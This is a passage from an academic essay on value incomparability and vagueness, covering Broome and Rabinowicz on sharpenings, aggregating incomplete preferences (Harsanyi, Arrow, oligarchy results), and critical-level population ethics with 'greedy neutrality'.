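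The account also inherits a well-known problem from the wider theory that explains value by the attitudes that things deserve. Sometimes you ought to prefer something only because the preference would be useful, as when someone will reward you for having it, but this doesn't make the thing better. Rabinowicz acknowledges that the theory needs a way to exclude such cases.

### Sharpenings that contain gaps

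Rabinowicz aims to show that vagueness can coexist with incomparability in the broad sense, which includes parity. He does this by letting it be vague which rankings of the options are permissible. A sharpening then specifies a set of permissible rankings, which need not contain only one.

The next table adapts his construction to the example of the philosophy job and the two banking jobs, and leaves out ties for simplicity. Only two rankings are permissible on the strict sharpening, and a third is also permissible on the lenient sharpening.

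| Ranking, best first | Strict sharpening | Lenient sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 banking, philosophy, $150,000 banking | Permissible | Permissible |
| $200,000 banking, $150,000 banking, philosophy | Permissible | Permissible |
| Philosophy, $200,000 banking, $150,000 banking | Not permissible | Permissible |

On both sharpenings, you are permitted to prefer either the philosophy job or the $150,000 banking job, so these two are definitely on a par. The $200,000 banking job is better than the philosophy job on the strict sharpening and on a par with it on the lenient one, so it is borderline whether the $200,000 job is better. The zone of parity therefore has a vague edge, which Broome's collapsing argument was meant to rule out.

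This model proves only that the combination is consistent, and gives us no reason to think that real careers are like this. But it does expose the vagueness account's assumption that each sharpening ranks every pair. Broome's method of sharpenings, which philosophers call supervaluation, does not require this. On each sharpening, logic guarantees only that medicine is either better than philosophy or not, and that philosophy is either better than medicine or not. If neither is better, it does not follow that they are equally good.

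So we can conclude that one of the conventional comparisons definitely holds only if we also assume that every sharpening is a complete ordering. The weighted sum satisfies this assumption, and Broome's solution to the young man's two choices depends on it.

### Whether the meaning of "more" rules out gaps

A linguistic argument could supply the premise. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that completeness belongs to the logic of comparative expressions. Their principle is that if two things are each at least as F as itself, then one is at least as F as the other. The condition excludes things to which F doesn't apply, so the principle doesn't imply that the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two can be compared in height. If the principle is part of what comparatives mean, no admissible sharpening of "better" can have gaps.

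Dorr and colleagues draw their evidence from ordinary reasoning. If someone tells you medicine isn't as good a career as philosophy, you conclude that philosophy is better. If they tell you medicine is no better than philosophy, you conclude that philosophy is at least as good. Such inferences also seem valid with "beautiful", "interesting" and even invented adjectives. But if medicine and philosophy were incomparable or on a par, the premises would be true and the conclusions false. Dorr and colleagues think completeness best explains why we find the inferences so natural. They don't use the collapsing principle, which they reject.

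People hesitate to say that Mozart was not as creative as Michelangelo, although according to Raz and Chang this is true. Dorr and colleagues can explain the hesitation easily, because on their view the sentence implies that Michelangelo was more creative. Someone who believes in gaps has to say that the sentence only suggests this. We usually compare things that we can rank, so "not as good" normally suggests "worse", even if it doesn't strictly mean it.

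Chang might look for counterexamples instead. She doubts that, given a bicycle and a piece of timber, one must be at least as bulky as the other, though she admits that this is controversial. Dorr and colleagues could reply that "bulky" is vague and that every sharpening ranks the two. They also discuss expressions that seem to break their rule. For example, logicians sometimes say that one theory is at least as strong as another when it entails the other, and often neither theory entails the other. Dorr and colleagues treat this as a special use that does not combine the ordinary meanings of "strong" and "as".

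Their argument is therefore about comparatives in ordinary language, and people can still define a relation with gaps. The student could still use her partial ordering by security and interest, but she would not be using "better" in its ordinary sense. She can't avoid the argument by asking which career she has more reason to choose, because "more reason" is also a comparative. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *Consequences of comparability*, conclude that all agents have complete preferences and that there is almost always some unique thing we ought to do. They concede that these claims may seem absurd.

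Dorr and colleagues also reject Rabinowicz's definition of "better". They think there may be cases where you are not required to prefer x, to prefer y or to be indifferent. If their principle is true, one of the conventional comparisons still holds in such a case, so x might be better than y even though you are not required to prefer it. The student could then be free to prefer either career even if the ordering of careers were complete.

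Another set of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. This principle is hard to reconcile with gaps. Suppose that M and M+ are both incomparable with P, and that M+ is a good career while M is not. If P is good, it is better than M, and if P is not good, M+ is better than P. Either way, P is comparable with M or M+, contrary to the supposition. So the boundary of "good career" could never fall between two medical careers that are both incomparable with P.

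*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. One way to resist these arguments is to deny Strong Monotonicity, but then a good career need not be better than one that isn't good. Someone who already accepts that very different careers can be unranked may find this tolerable, since P could meet the standard for a good career because of its intellectual interest, while M narrowly fails it but is still more secure.

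## Combining values without a complete ordering

Philosophers still dispute whether the student's two careers are incomparable or only vaguely ranked. A health authority can combine values before this dispute is settled. A ranking with gaps can have the same form as a set of complete rankings that disagree, so many of the same aggregation methods work for both.

### Every partial ordering is an agreement among complete ones

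Suppose the student ranks better-paid medicine (M+) above medicine (M) and leaves philosophy (P) unranked against both. A complete ordering extends her ranking if it keeps every comparison she has made and fills in the rest. One such ordering, from best to worst, is M+, M, P; another is P, M+, M. Both place M+ above M, but they disagree about whether P is above or below the other two, so the only comparison they share is the one she started with.

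Every partial ordering is the intersection of a collection of complete orderings. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a partial ordering without ties has at least one complete extension. In 1941 Dushnik and Miller showed that such an ordering is the intersection of a collection of complete orderings, so x is above y in the partial ordering if and only if x is above y in every member of the collection. David Donaldson and John Weymark proved in 1998 that partial orderings with ties are also intersections of complete orderings. Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, gives a shorter proof. He treats each group of tied options as a single item, applies the 1941 theorem to these items, and then puts the options back.

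These theorems rest on the fact that if x and y are unranked, we can add either "x is above y" or "y is above x" to the ranking, along with everything that then follows by transitivity, without contradicting any comparison already in it. Some complete extensions therefore put x first and others put y first, so their intersection leaves the pair unranked.

Broome's definite comparisons are those that hold on every sharpening, while Raz's hold in a single ordering that may have gaps. By the theorem, any ordering with gaps matches the unanimous verdicts of some collection of complete orderings. An authority that uses only the definite comparisons can therefore proceed in the same way on either account. It would describe the procedure differently, because the complete orderings are sharpenings of "better" for Broome but only a mathematical device for Raz.

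If Broome is right, the partial ordering leaves something out. Adding a third ordering, M+, P, M, to the two above would not change their intersection, so the student's partial ordering would stay the same. But philosophy might then lie between the two medical careers, whereas with only the first two orderings it definitely does not. We also can't tell from the partial ordering whether Sartre's young man definitely made a mistake, because that depends on what is true on each sharpening separately.

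Finding a short list of complete orderings that reproduces a given partial one can also be hard. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that finding the smallest number of scores that will represent a finite partial ordering is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. Even deciding whether three scores are enough is NP-hard.

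### Two scores and a range of weights

The theorem guarantees that suitable complete orderings exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. When options have scores on several values, the natural source is a range of weights. Suppose we score options from 0 to 10 on each of two values, with weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second, where *w* may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. In this example, one option is better than another if its weighted total is higher at every weight in the range. This is a unanimity rule applied to the complete orderings that the admissible weights produce.

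| Option | Scores | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| B | (2, 8) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| A+ | (8.5, 2.5) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| C | (3, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A and B are unranked because B is ahead at a weight of 0.4 and A is ahead at 0.6. A+ is half a point ahead of A at every weight but still behind B at 0.4, so the example passes the small-improvement test.

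If we add *g* to both of A's scores, its total becomes 2 + 6*w* + *g*, while B's is still 8 − 6*w*. A's total minus B's is 12*w* − 6 + *g*, which is smallest at *w* = 0.4, where it equals *g* − 1.2. The improved A is therefore better than B at every weight only if *g* is more than 1.2.

If *g* is exactly 1.2, the improved option ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and is ahead at every other weight. Broome would then say only that the improved option is definitely at least as good as B. Economists usually call one option better if it is at least as good on every ordering and the reverse is not true, so they would already call the improved option better. The two definitions differ only when there are ties like this.

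C loses to both A and B, although neither of them beats it on both scores. If we knew nothing about the weights, we could rank one option above another only if it were at least as good on both values and better on one, so we could not rank C against A or B. But A beats C at any weight above one sixth, and B beats C at any weight below five sixths, so we would reach the same verdict with a much wider range of weights than the one in the example.

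These comparisons were easy to check. Each total changes at a constant rate as *w* changes, so an option that is ahead at both ends of the range is ahead everywhere in between. We can therefore replace each option's two original scores with its totals at 0.4 and 0.6, and call one option better than another if both of its totals are higher.

### Several utility functions in place of one

Decision theorists have a more general version of this model that also covers risky options. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a utility function gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, if a person's preferences between lotteries are complete and satisfy a few other conditions, that person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility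 function.

Aumann dropped completeness from this theory in 1962. Later work by Shapley and Baucells in 1998, and by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004, established what takes the place of the single function. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the result as follows. Suppose a person's preferences are transitive and rank every lottery as at least as good as itself. Suppose also that they meet two further conditions:

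- Independence: if we mix two lotteries with the same chance of a third, their ranking does not change.
- Continuity: a ranking that holds for a series of lotteries also holds for the lottery that the series approaches.

Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if the expected utility of *p* is at least that of *q* for every function *u* in *U*.

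The preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough. In the example with two scores, *U* contains one function for each weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

Surprisingly, the model implies that in hard cases a gamble can be better than an option even though none of the gamble's possible results is. Let D be an option with scores of 4.9 on both values, so that its total is 4.9 at every weight. The totals of A and B each range from 4.4 to 5.6 depending on the weight, so both are unranked against D. But a fair coin toss between A and B has an expected total of 5 at every weight, so the toss is better than D.

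Someone who thinks these comparisons are vague can easily accept this. At every weight, at least one of A and B has a higher total than D, so it is definitely true that the coin toss offers a chance of something better. A follower of Raz will find this harder to accept, because he thinks it is simply false that either A or B is better than D. If he uses this model, he has to say that a lottery can be better than D even though none of its possible outcomes is. He could avoid this by giving up independence or continuity, but he would then lose the theorem that represents his ranking by a set of utility functions.

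### From one weighted sum to many

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used expected utility to show how we can combine the preferences of several people. Suppose that each person, and society as a whole, has complete preferences of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern described. Suppose also that whenever everyone thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, society agrees. Harsanyi showed that the social utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

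*u*₀ = *θ*₁*u*₁ + *θ*₂*u*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ + *γ*,

where none of the weights *θ* is negative and the constant *γ* makes no difference to the ranking. Roughly, the condition of agreement makes society's evaluation of a lottery depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Because all of these are averages over the same outcomes, the dependence has to be linear.

Danan and colleagues prove a similar theorem without completeness. Each person has a set of utility functions, and so does society. Given a technical condition, which holds whenever people's preferences agree to a certain minimal extent, society respects unanimous agreement if and only if each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. Society then has a set of weighted sums instead of a single one, and it ranks one lottery at least as high as another when the first has at least as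 much expected utility under every sum in the set.

For example, suppose policy X gives Ann 2 units of utility more than policy Y. Bo has two utility functions. He loses a unit under X on one and gains a unit on the other, so he can't rank the policies. If Ann and Bo have equal weight, the total advantage of X is 1 on Bo's first function and 3 on his second, so X is better for society. If Ann gained only half a unit, the totals would be −0.5 and 1.5, and society couldn't rank the policies either. Society can therefore sometimes rank two policies even when one of its members can't.

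The theorem allows the social ranking to have more gaps than any individual's, because society can leave the weights undecided even when every individual ranking is complete. The social ranking can also have fewer gaps, because society may settle on one utility function for each person and one set of weights, which gives a complete ordering even if no individual has one. Danan and colleagues also show that we can't always describe the social ranking by listing the admissible weights and the admissible utility functions separately. For example, society might give Ann three quarters of the weight when it uses one of Bo's two functions and one quarter when it uses the other, without accepting the remaining two combinations.

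Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, think this is too much freedom. Even if all citizens are undecided in exactly the same way, a planner can discard most of their utility functions and rank everything. They therefore add a condition, Pareto*, under which society must deny that x is at least as good as y if every person denies it. If there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone definitely ranks the same way, Pareto* requires society to keep a weighted sum for every possible combination of individual utility functions. Together with the ordinary condition of agreement, it also implies that if everyone has the same set of functions, society must have that set too, apart from differences of scale.

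Pareto* is reasonable when people are unsure of their own tastes, which is the case Kurata and Nakamura have in mind, but it is doubtful when the gaps come from the vagueness of a shared word. Suppose that policy X gives Ann life A from the table, with scores of (8, 2), and gives Bo life B, with scores of (2, 8). Policy Y swaps the two lives. If the first score has weight *w*, life A is worth 2 + 6*w* and life B is worth 8 − 6*w*, so the total is 10 under either policy, whatever *w* is. So if we value both lives by the same standard, the policies are definitely equally good. But X and Y are unranked for both Ann and Bo, so Pareto* requires society to leave them unranked too.

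The conflict arises from combinations that use different weights for different people. With 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Bo, for example, X scores 11.2 and Y scores 8.8. If the weights express what Ann and Bo each care about, we have no reason to exclude this combination. But if each weight is a way of making "better life" precise, a single sharpening should use the same weight for both lives. Broome would then have good reason to reject Pareto*.

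*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) uses a weaker condition about gaps that doesn't cause this problem. In its simplest form, the condition requires society to leave two options unranked when one person can't rank them and everyone else is indifferent between them. It doesn't apply to the swapped lives, because neither person can rank the options in that case.

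McCarthy and colleagues add this to the Strong Pareto principle and to the conditions that society must respect unanimous indifference and unanimous preference. If the individual and social rankings also satisfy independence, and the population is finite, the social ranking is given by the sum of individual utilities. This matches Harsanyi's theorem, except that a utility need not be a single number. In the example, life A's utility is the pair of totals (4.4, 5.6), and life B's is (5.6, 4.4). If we add the pairs, both policies come to (10, 10). We rank two such pairs only when one is at least as high as the other in both places.

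Their theorem also drops continuity, so it allows some goods to matter only as tie-breakers. In their example, a woman values fame and love infinitely more than money. Her weight on fame can be anything from one third to two thirds, so she prefers two units of either fame or love to one unit of the other, but can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love. Money matters only when two options give her exactly the same amounts of both. We can write such a person's utility as a table of numbers, in which each row represents one complete ranking and the later numbers in a row only break ties left by the earlier ones. Harsanyi's original theorem is the special case in which each table contains a single number.

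The individuals in the mathematics need not be people. McCarthy and colleagues mention that economists often use whole generations instead, and we could just as well use the values that matter in one person's life. The student's security and intellectual interest would then take the places of Ann and Bo. Under the condition of agreement, a career that is at least as good as another on both values would be at least as good overall.

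Disagreement about probabilities is a more serious obstacle to Harsanyi's method than gaps in people's preferences. Danan and colleagues cite a series of results, beginning in 1979, showing that when people choose by their own estimates of the probabilities, aggregation of Harsanyi's kind is impossible unless they all have the same beliefs. A health authority can therefore combine incomplete preferences more easily than the preferences of people who disagree about whether a drug works.

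### Partial comparability between persons

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how large the weights on different people should be. To choose them, we have to compare one person's gains with another's losses, and these comparisons are often vague as well. Amartya Sen modelled this in 1970 by treating units of welfare as only partially comparable between people. The resulting ranking of social outcomes may be incomplete, as Duddy and Piggins (2016) note in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*.

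One simple method uses a range of conversion rates. Suppose one unit of Bo's welfare is worth at least half a unit of Ann's and at most two units. Under a policy, Ann gains 3 units and Bo loses 2. In Ann's units, Bo's loss is between 1 and 4, so the net effect is between +2 and −1, and the policy is unranked against doing nothing. If Ann gained 5 units instead, the net effect would be between +4 and +1, and the policy would be better than doing nothing at every rate.

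The narrower the range of admissible rates, the more complete the ranking. If every rate were admissible, we could approve only of policies that benefited someone and harmed nobody, whereas a single admissible rate would let us rank every pair of policies. Most people probably accept a range somewhere in between. They agree with Broome that the good fortune in his example should go to the person in grinding poverty, but can't give an exact rate.

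This approach also lets an authority act on the comparisons it is sure of before it has decided the rest. If it narrows the range of rates after further thought, any comparison that held at all the original rates still holds at all the remaining ones. Narrowing the range can therefore add new comparisons, but it never forces the authority to reverse an old one.

### Arrow's conditions and the veto

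The methods described so far use information about how large people's gains and losses are. Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about rules that use only people's rankings. The question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it, is which procedures can derive a collective ordering of the alternatives from people's preferences. Arrow's rules take a complete ordering from each person and produce a complete ordering for society. There must be at least three alternatives, and the rule has to meet three further conditions:

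- It works for every possible combination of individual orderings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, not on where they place other alternatives.

Arrow showed that only a dictatorship satisfies all of this. There has to be one person whose strict preferences always become society's.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, asked what happens if the social ranking must still be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. An oligarchy, or group of people, then replaces Arrow's dictator. If all its members prefer x to y, society ranks x above y, whatever anyone else prefers. Each member also has a veto, since society can't rank y at least as high as x if even one member prefers x to y. When two members have opposite preferences about a pair, society therefore leaves it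 unranked.

A group is decisive if society always adopts the preferences its members all share. Everyone together is decisive, so there must be a smallest decisive group, and the veto comes from this group.

1. Suppose that Ann belongs to the smallest decisive group and prefers x to y, but society ranks y at least as high as x.
2. Choose a third alternative, w. Ann, and any other members who prefer x to y, place w between the two. The remaining members place w below both x and y. Everyone outside the group prefers w to y. By Arrow's last condition, these choices don't affect the social ranking of x and y.
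3. Every member of the group prefers x to w, so society ranks x above w.
4. Society therefore ranks y above w (from 1 and 3, by transitivity).
5. But the only people who prefer y to w are the remaining members of the group, and everyone else prefers w. So this smaller set of people has overruled everyone else.
6. By a standard lemma in the proof of Arrow's theorem, a group that can do this for one pair is decisive for every pair. But then the original group was not the smallest decisive one.

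A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If we require the rule to treat everyone alike, the oligarchy must be the whole society, and everyone has a veto. If we also strengthen the condition about agreement to cover cases in which some people are indifferent, the only rule left is that society ranks x at least as high as y if and only if everyone does. Weymark describes this as a trade-off, because sharing power more widely means leaving more pairs unranked.

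The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who proved an earlier theorem about oligarchies, thought oligarchy was a poor way to govern a large group, however many people held a veto. A small oligarchy is undemocratic, and in a large one, as Duddy and Piggins quote him, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy."

We can rank every pair by counting two options as equally good whenever people disagree about which is better, but "equally good" is then no longer transitive. Sen studied a rule of this kind, and Gibbard's theorem covers it. If we treat the two scores in the earlier example as voters, they disagree about A and B, and also about A+ and B, so the rule counts both pairs as equally good, even though A+ is better than A on both scores. The small-improvement test was supposed to exclude this combination of judgments.

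Arrow's conditions lead to something worse than vetoes if we insist on a complete ordering, so the gaps in the ordering aren't to blame for the vetoes. Much of the trouble comes from ignoring how large people's gains and losses are. The two scores also disagree about A and C, with A ahead 8 to 3 on the first and behind 2 to 3 on the second. A rule that gives each score a veto leaves A and C unranked, although A's gain of 5 on one value outweighs its loss of 1 on the other at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Because weighted sums can use this difference in size, which Arrow's rules must ignore, an authority with reasonable scores and a rough idea of the weights can avoid much of the paralysis that Gibbard described.

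Duddy and Piggins try to weaken the veto instead, by letting social preference come in degrees. They borrow Broome's distinction between hard and soft incommensurateness and suggest, as an example, that x is socially preferred to y to a degree equal to the proportion of people who prefer it. Suppose three members of a committee rank three treatments, from best to worst, in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; and X, Z, Y. If everyone has an ordinary veto, the committee can conclude only that X is better than Z. On the proportional rule, one dissenter makes a preference less than fully true but not completely false, so the committee also prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, each to degree two thirds.

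Whether this works depends on what transitivity means when preferences have degrees. If half of the people rank three options z, x, y from best to worst and the other half rank them y, z, x, then half prefer x to y and half prefer y to z, but nobody prefers x to z. The degrees of preference for x over y and for y over z are positive, but the degree for x over z is zero. Duddy and Piggins show that if the definition of transitivity rules this out, the ordinary veto returns. Broome would also object to using shares of votes as degrees of truth, because the general version of his collapsing principle would then turn a bare majority into a definite preference.

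Individual rankings may have gaps too. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if both the individual rankings and the social one can be incomplete. But Pini and colleagues proved in 2009 that dictatorship returns if every ranking must have either a best option, at least as good as all the others, or a worst one. This matters to an authority that would accept gaps lower down if it could always identify the best treatment. Weymark points out that a finite list of treatments always includes at least one that no other beats. But there may be several, and they may be unranked against each other.

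### Voting among sharpenings

Requiring all sharpenings to agree leaves many pairs of options unranked. We could instead count sharpenings, and call one option better than another if it is ahead on most of the admissible weights.

With two values and one weight, voting among the weights gives a complete ordering. The difference between two options' totals changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so an option ahead at the middle weight is also ahead on more than half of the range. Voting among the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore always gives the same result as using a weight of 0.5.

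But the result depends on how we count the sharpenings. Suppose we make A slightly worse, with scores of (7.88, 1.88). A is then ahead of B at every weight above 0.51, which is 45 per cent of the range, so B wins. We could equally describe the weights by their ratio, *w*/(1 − *w*), which runs from about 0.67 to 1.5. A is ahead of B when the ratio is above about 1.04, which is 55 per cent of this range, so B loses. The admissible sharpenings are the same in both cases, and the meaning of "better" does not determine which way of counting them is right.

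With three values, the vote may not produce an ordering. The next example has three sharpenings, each of which gives one value a weight of 0.6 and the other two a weight of 0.2.

| Option | Scores | Total if the first value has most weight | Total if the second has most weight | Total if the third has most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (9, 3, 6) | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Y | (6, 9, 3) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
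| Z | (3, 6, 9) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

X is ahead of Y on two of the three sharpenings, Y is ahead of Z on two, and Z is ahead of X on two. Majority voting therefore ranks them in a cycle, like the one Hedden constructed with three students and their careers. The cycle arises because a different majority supports each step. It doesn't come from gaps, since every sharpening is a complete ordering. The unanimity rule leaves all three options unranked.

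Requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent cycles. With a hundred options and a hundred sharpenings that rotate them in the same way, ninety-nine of the sharpenings support each step of the cycle. Some rules avoid cycles by other means, but they have to give up much of majority rule. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions and guarantee only that strict social preferences never form a cycle. They proved that if there are more alternatives than voters, at least one voter can veto the result for a certain share of pairs, and that this share approaches one as the number of alternatives grows. If the voters are sharpenings, a single sharpening could then block almost any comparison, as it can under the unanimity rule.

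## Adding people: how an indeterminate value spreads through a total

In the examples so far, the same people exist whichever option we choose. But many policies affect who will exist. If a government makes its roads safer, some of the people it saves will later have children, and those children will have descendants. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome asks how to add up value in such cases and concludes that one of the quantities in the sum is vague.

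### Neutral about making happy people

The descendants of people saved by safer roads will usually have far more wellbeing in total than the people themselves. Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that economists leave these descendants out when they put a value on road safety. He thinks this reflects a common intuition, which the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed as "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A shortage of resources doesn't explain the intuition, because existing people use resources too and we still try to keep them alive.

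Broome interprets the intuition as a claim about value, namely that a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. But adding someone whose life is full of suffering makes the world worse, and some people think that adding someone with an extremely good life makes it better. The claim is therefore supposed to hold only within a neutral range of wellbeing between these extremes.

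The small-improvement test, applied to a new life, shows that "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good" here. Suppose lifetime wellbeing levels of 3 and 7 are both in the neutral range. If adding a person at either level left the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the world where the extra person has 7 is better because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

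A defender of the neutral range can say instead that the enlarged world and the original are incomparable. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends this answer against Broome, who objects that it looks like a fudge. Sartre's young man has to weigh patriotism against love for his mother, but Broome argues that merely adding a person creates no such conflict, because if people have value, one world contains more of it than the other.

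Broome also applies his collapsing argument to the neutral range. The top of the range is surely vague, so at some levels of wellbeing it is borderline whether an added life makes the world better, although it definitely doesn't make it worse. The collapsing principle rules this out. Rabinowicz replies with Carlson's counterexample of two philosophers, Alf and Beth. But Alf and Beth are equally good if Alf isn't better, whereas Rabinowicz needs the worlds with and without the added life to be incomparable if the life doesn't make the world better.

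### One neutral level, vaguely placed

In place of a neutral range, Broome proposes a single neutral level, *c*. If the people in a world have lifetime wellbeing *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, the value of the world is

(*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*).

An added person makes the world better if her wellbeing is above *c* and worse if it is below *c*. If it is exactly *c*, the world is equally good with or without her. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson had already proposed a similar theory, which they called critical-level utilitarianism. Broome adds that it is vague where *c* lies.

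Each admissible value of *c* is a sharpening of "better" and gives a complete ordering of worlds. A comparison is definite if it holds at every admissible *c*, as under the unanimity rule for weights. If two worlds contain equally many people, we subtract *c* the same number of times from each, so its vagueness doesn't affect the comparison. If one world contains ten more people than the other, the difference between their totals varies over a range ten times as wide as the range of *c*.

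In the table below, *c* may lie anywhere from 0 to 10, where 0 is the level at which a life is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. Rabinowicz sets the scale this way, although Broome prefers not to compare a life with non-existence.

| Change to the world | Effect on the total if *c* = 0 | Effect on the total if *c* = 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people lose 40 in all | −40 | −40 | Definitely worse |
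| One person added at 5 | +5 | −5 | Indeterminate |
| Ten people added at 5 | +50 | −50 | Indeterminate |
| Ten people added at 5, existing people lose 40 | +10 | −90 | Indeterminate |
| Ten people added at 5, existing people gain 40 | +90 | −10 | Indeterminate |
| Ten people added at 5, existing people lose 60 | −10 | −110 | Definitely worse |

A loss of 40 is definitely bad by itself. When ten new people come with it, the total changes by 10 − 10*c*, which is positive if *c* is below 1 and negative if *c* is above 1, so the change is no longer definitely for the worse. A gain of 40 stops being a definite improvement in the same way.

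Ten people at 5 can absorb any loss or gain of less than 50, and a million can absorb any loss or gain of less than five million. People at other levels in the range absorb losses and gains unequally. For example, a person added at 9 can absorb a loss of up to 9 but a gain of only up to 1.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome first noticed this absorption in the theory he rejects, where it does not depend on any formula for the total. Rabinowicz illustrates it with four small worlds. The numbers represent lifetime wellbeing, and both 1 and 3 are in the neutral range.

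| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | Does not exist |

1. B is A with Cain added at a neutral level, so A and B are incomparable. For the same reason, C and D are incomparable.
2. C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and wellbeing is more equal.
3. If A were better than C, or equally good, it would be better than B (from 2). But A and B are incomparable.
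4. A is better than D, because Eve is better off and Adam is no worse off.
5. If C were better than A, it would be better than D (from 4). But C and D are incomparable.
6. So A and C are incomparable (from 3 and 5).

Eve is worse off in world C than in A, and Cain is added, which is neutral. Broome thinks that something bad and something neutral should together be bad, yet C is not worse than A. He calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up the bad or good things that come with it.

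Broome's main example is global warming. Writing in 2005, he expected it to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for the foreseeable future. It will also change the size of the population, and that change will probably persist through every later generation. If neutrality is greedy, the effect on population will probably swallow up the badness of the deaths, and global warming will be neither good nor bad on the whole. Even working out the costs and benefits of a tax change would be pointless, since taxes affect how many children people have. Broome found this absurd and gave up the intuition of neutrality, at least as a claim about value. He left open the possibility that people have no moral responsibility to create good lives.

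### Whether vagueness is a cure

A vague neutral level is just as greedy, as Broome recognises. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam and Eve start with 30 and 40. Both then fall to 3, and a hundred people are added at 3. If the neutral level *c* is 1, the original world is worth 68 and the new one 204. If *c* is 3, the original is worth 64 and the new one 0. So even if *c* can only lie between 1 and 3, it is indeterminate whether the change makes things worse, although Adam and Eve have lost more than nine tenths of their combined wellbeing.

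Broome responds that he no longer calls adding a person neutral. On his view, an extra person nearly always makes the world better or worse, but it may be vague which. We would expect something neutral not to affect other values, but we have no reason to expect this of something that may be very good or very bad.

Rabinowicz thinks the objection to greedy neutrality depends on an ambiguity in "neutral". If a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, adding one to a bad change should give a bad result. But Broome introduced the neutrality intuition as the claim that an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. A change that makes the world incomparable in value with how it was before also fits that description, even though it doesn't leave the value the same.

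This is a good answer to the charge that greedy neutrality is incoherent, but it doesn't restore what made the intuition useful, which was permission to ignore changes in population. Neither Rabinowicz nor Broome can allow the road planner to leave the descendants out, because on both theories counting them may mean that a definite improvement is no longer definite.

The two theories also share most of their arithmetic. For Rabinowicz, each level in the neutral range gives a permissible ranking of worlds, calculated by the same sum that Broome uses. Incomplete rankings, which contain only the comparisons that several of these rankings share, are permissible too. A and C are then on a par, since we may prefer A if we set the level above 2 and C if we set it below 2. Rabinowicz also uses this to answer the charge of a fudge: reasonable people may set the level differently, so a comparison can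 be hard even though only one kind of value is at stake.

He considers it "counter-intuitively dogmatic" to say, with Broome, that there is only one neutral level and so only one permissible ranking, even if it is indeterminate which. But a single neutral level implies a single permissible ranking only if "better" means "what we are required to prefer", and Broome need not accept that definition.

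In both theories, adding ten people while the existing people lose 40 is definitely worse than adding the same ten without the loss, because the total is 40 lower at every *c*. The absorption affects only comparisons between populations of different sizes.

Calling the zone vague therefore changes how we explain the absorption and what we can do about it, but not how much the zone absorbs. If Broome is right, an authority that decides *c* is at least 2 has made "better" more precise, and can then say that ten people at 5 do not make up for a loss of 40. If Rabinowicz is right, the same decision excludes some rankings that people are permitted to have.

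Mozaffar Qizilbash, an economist, also defends incomparability, in the form of parity. In *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* (2007), he argues that Broome's worries about greed and vague edges do not decisively refute this view, and that similar worries arise for Broome's own. He develops one version further in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*. On this version, lives in the neutral range are "merely satisfactory", significantly better lives are flourishing, and significantly worse lives are miserable, with imprecise borders between them. If two things are on a par, any significant improvement to one makes it better than the other, so the neutral range cannot be very wide.

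A narrow range reduces the greed but doesn't remove it. If *c* lies between 4.5 and 5.5, adding one person at 5 can absorb a loss of nearly half a unit, and adding a million can absorb nearly half a million units. Policies that change the population for centuries may add or remove many more than a million people.

### Chains of small trade-offs

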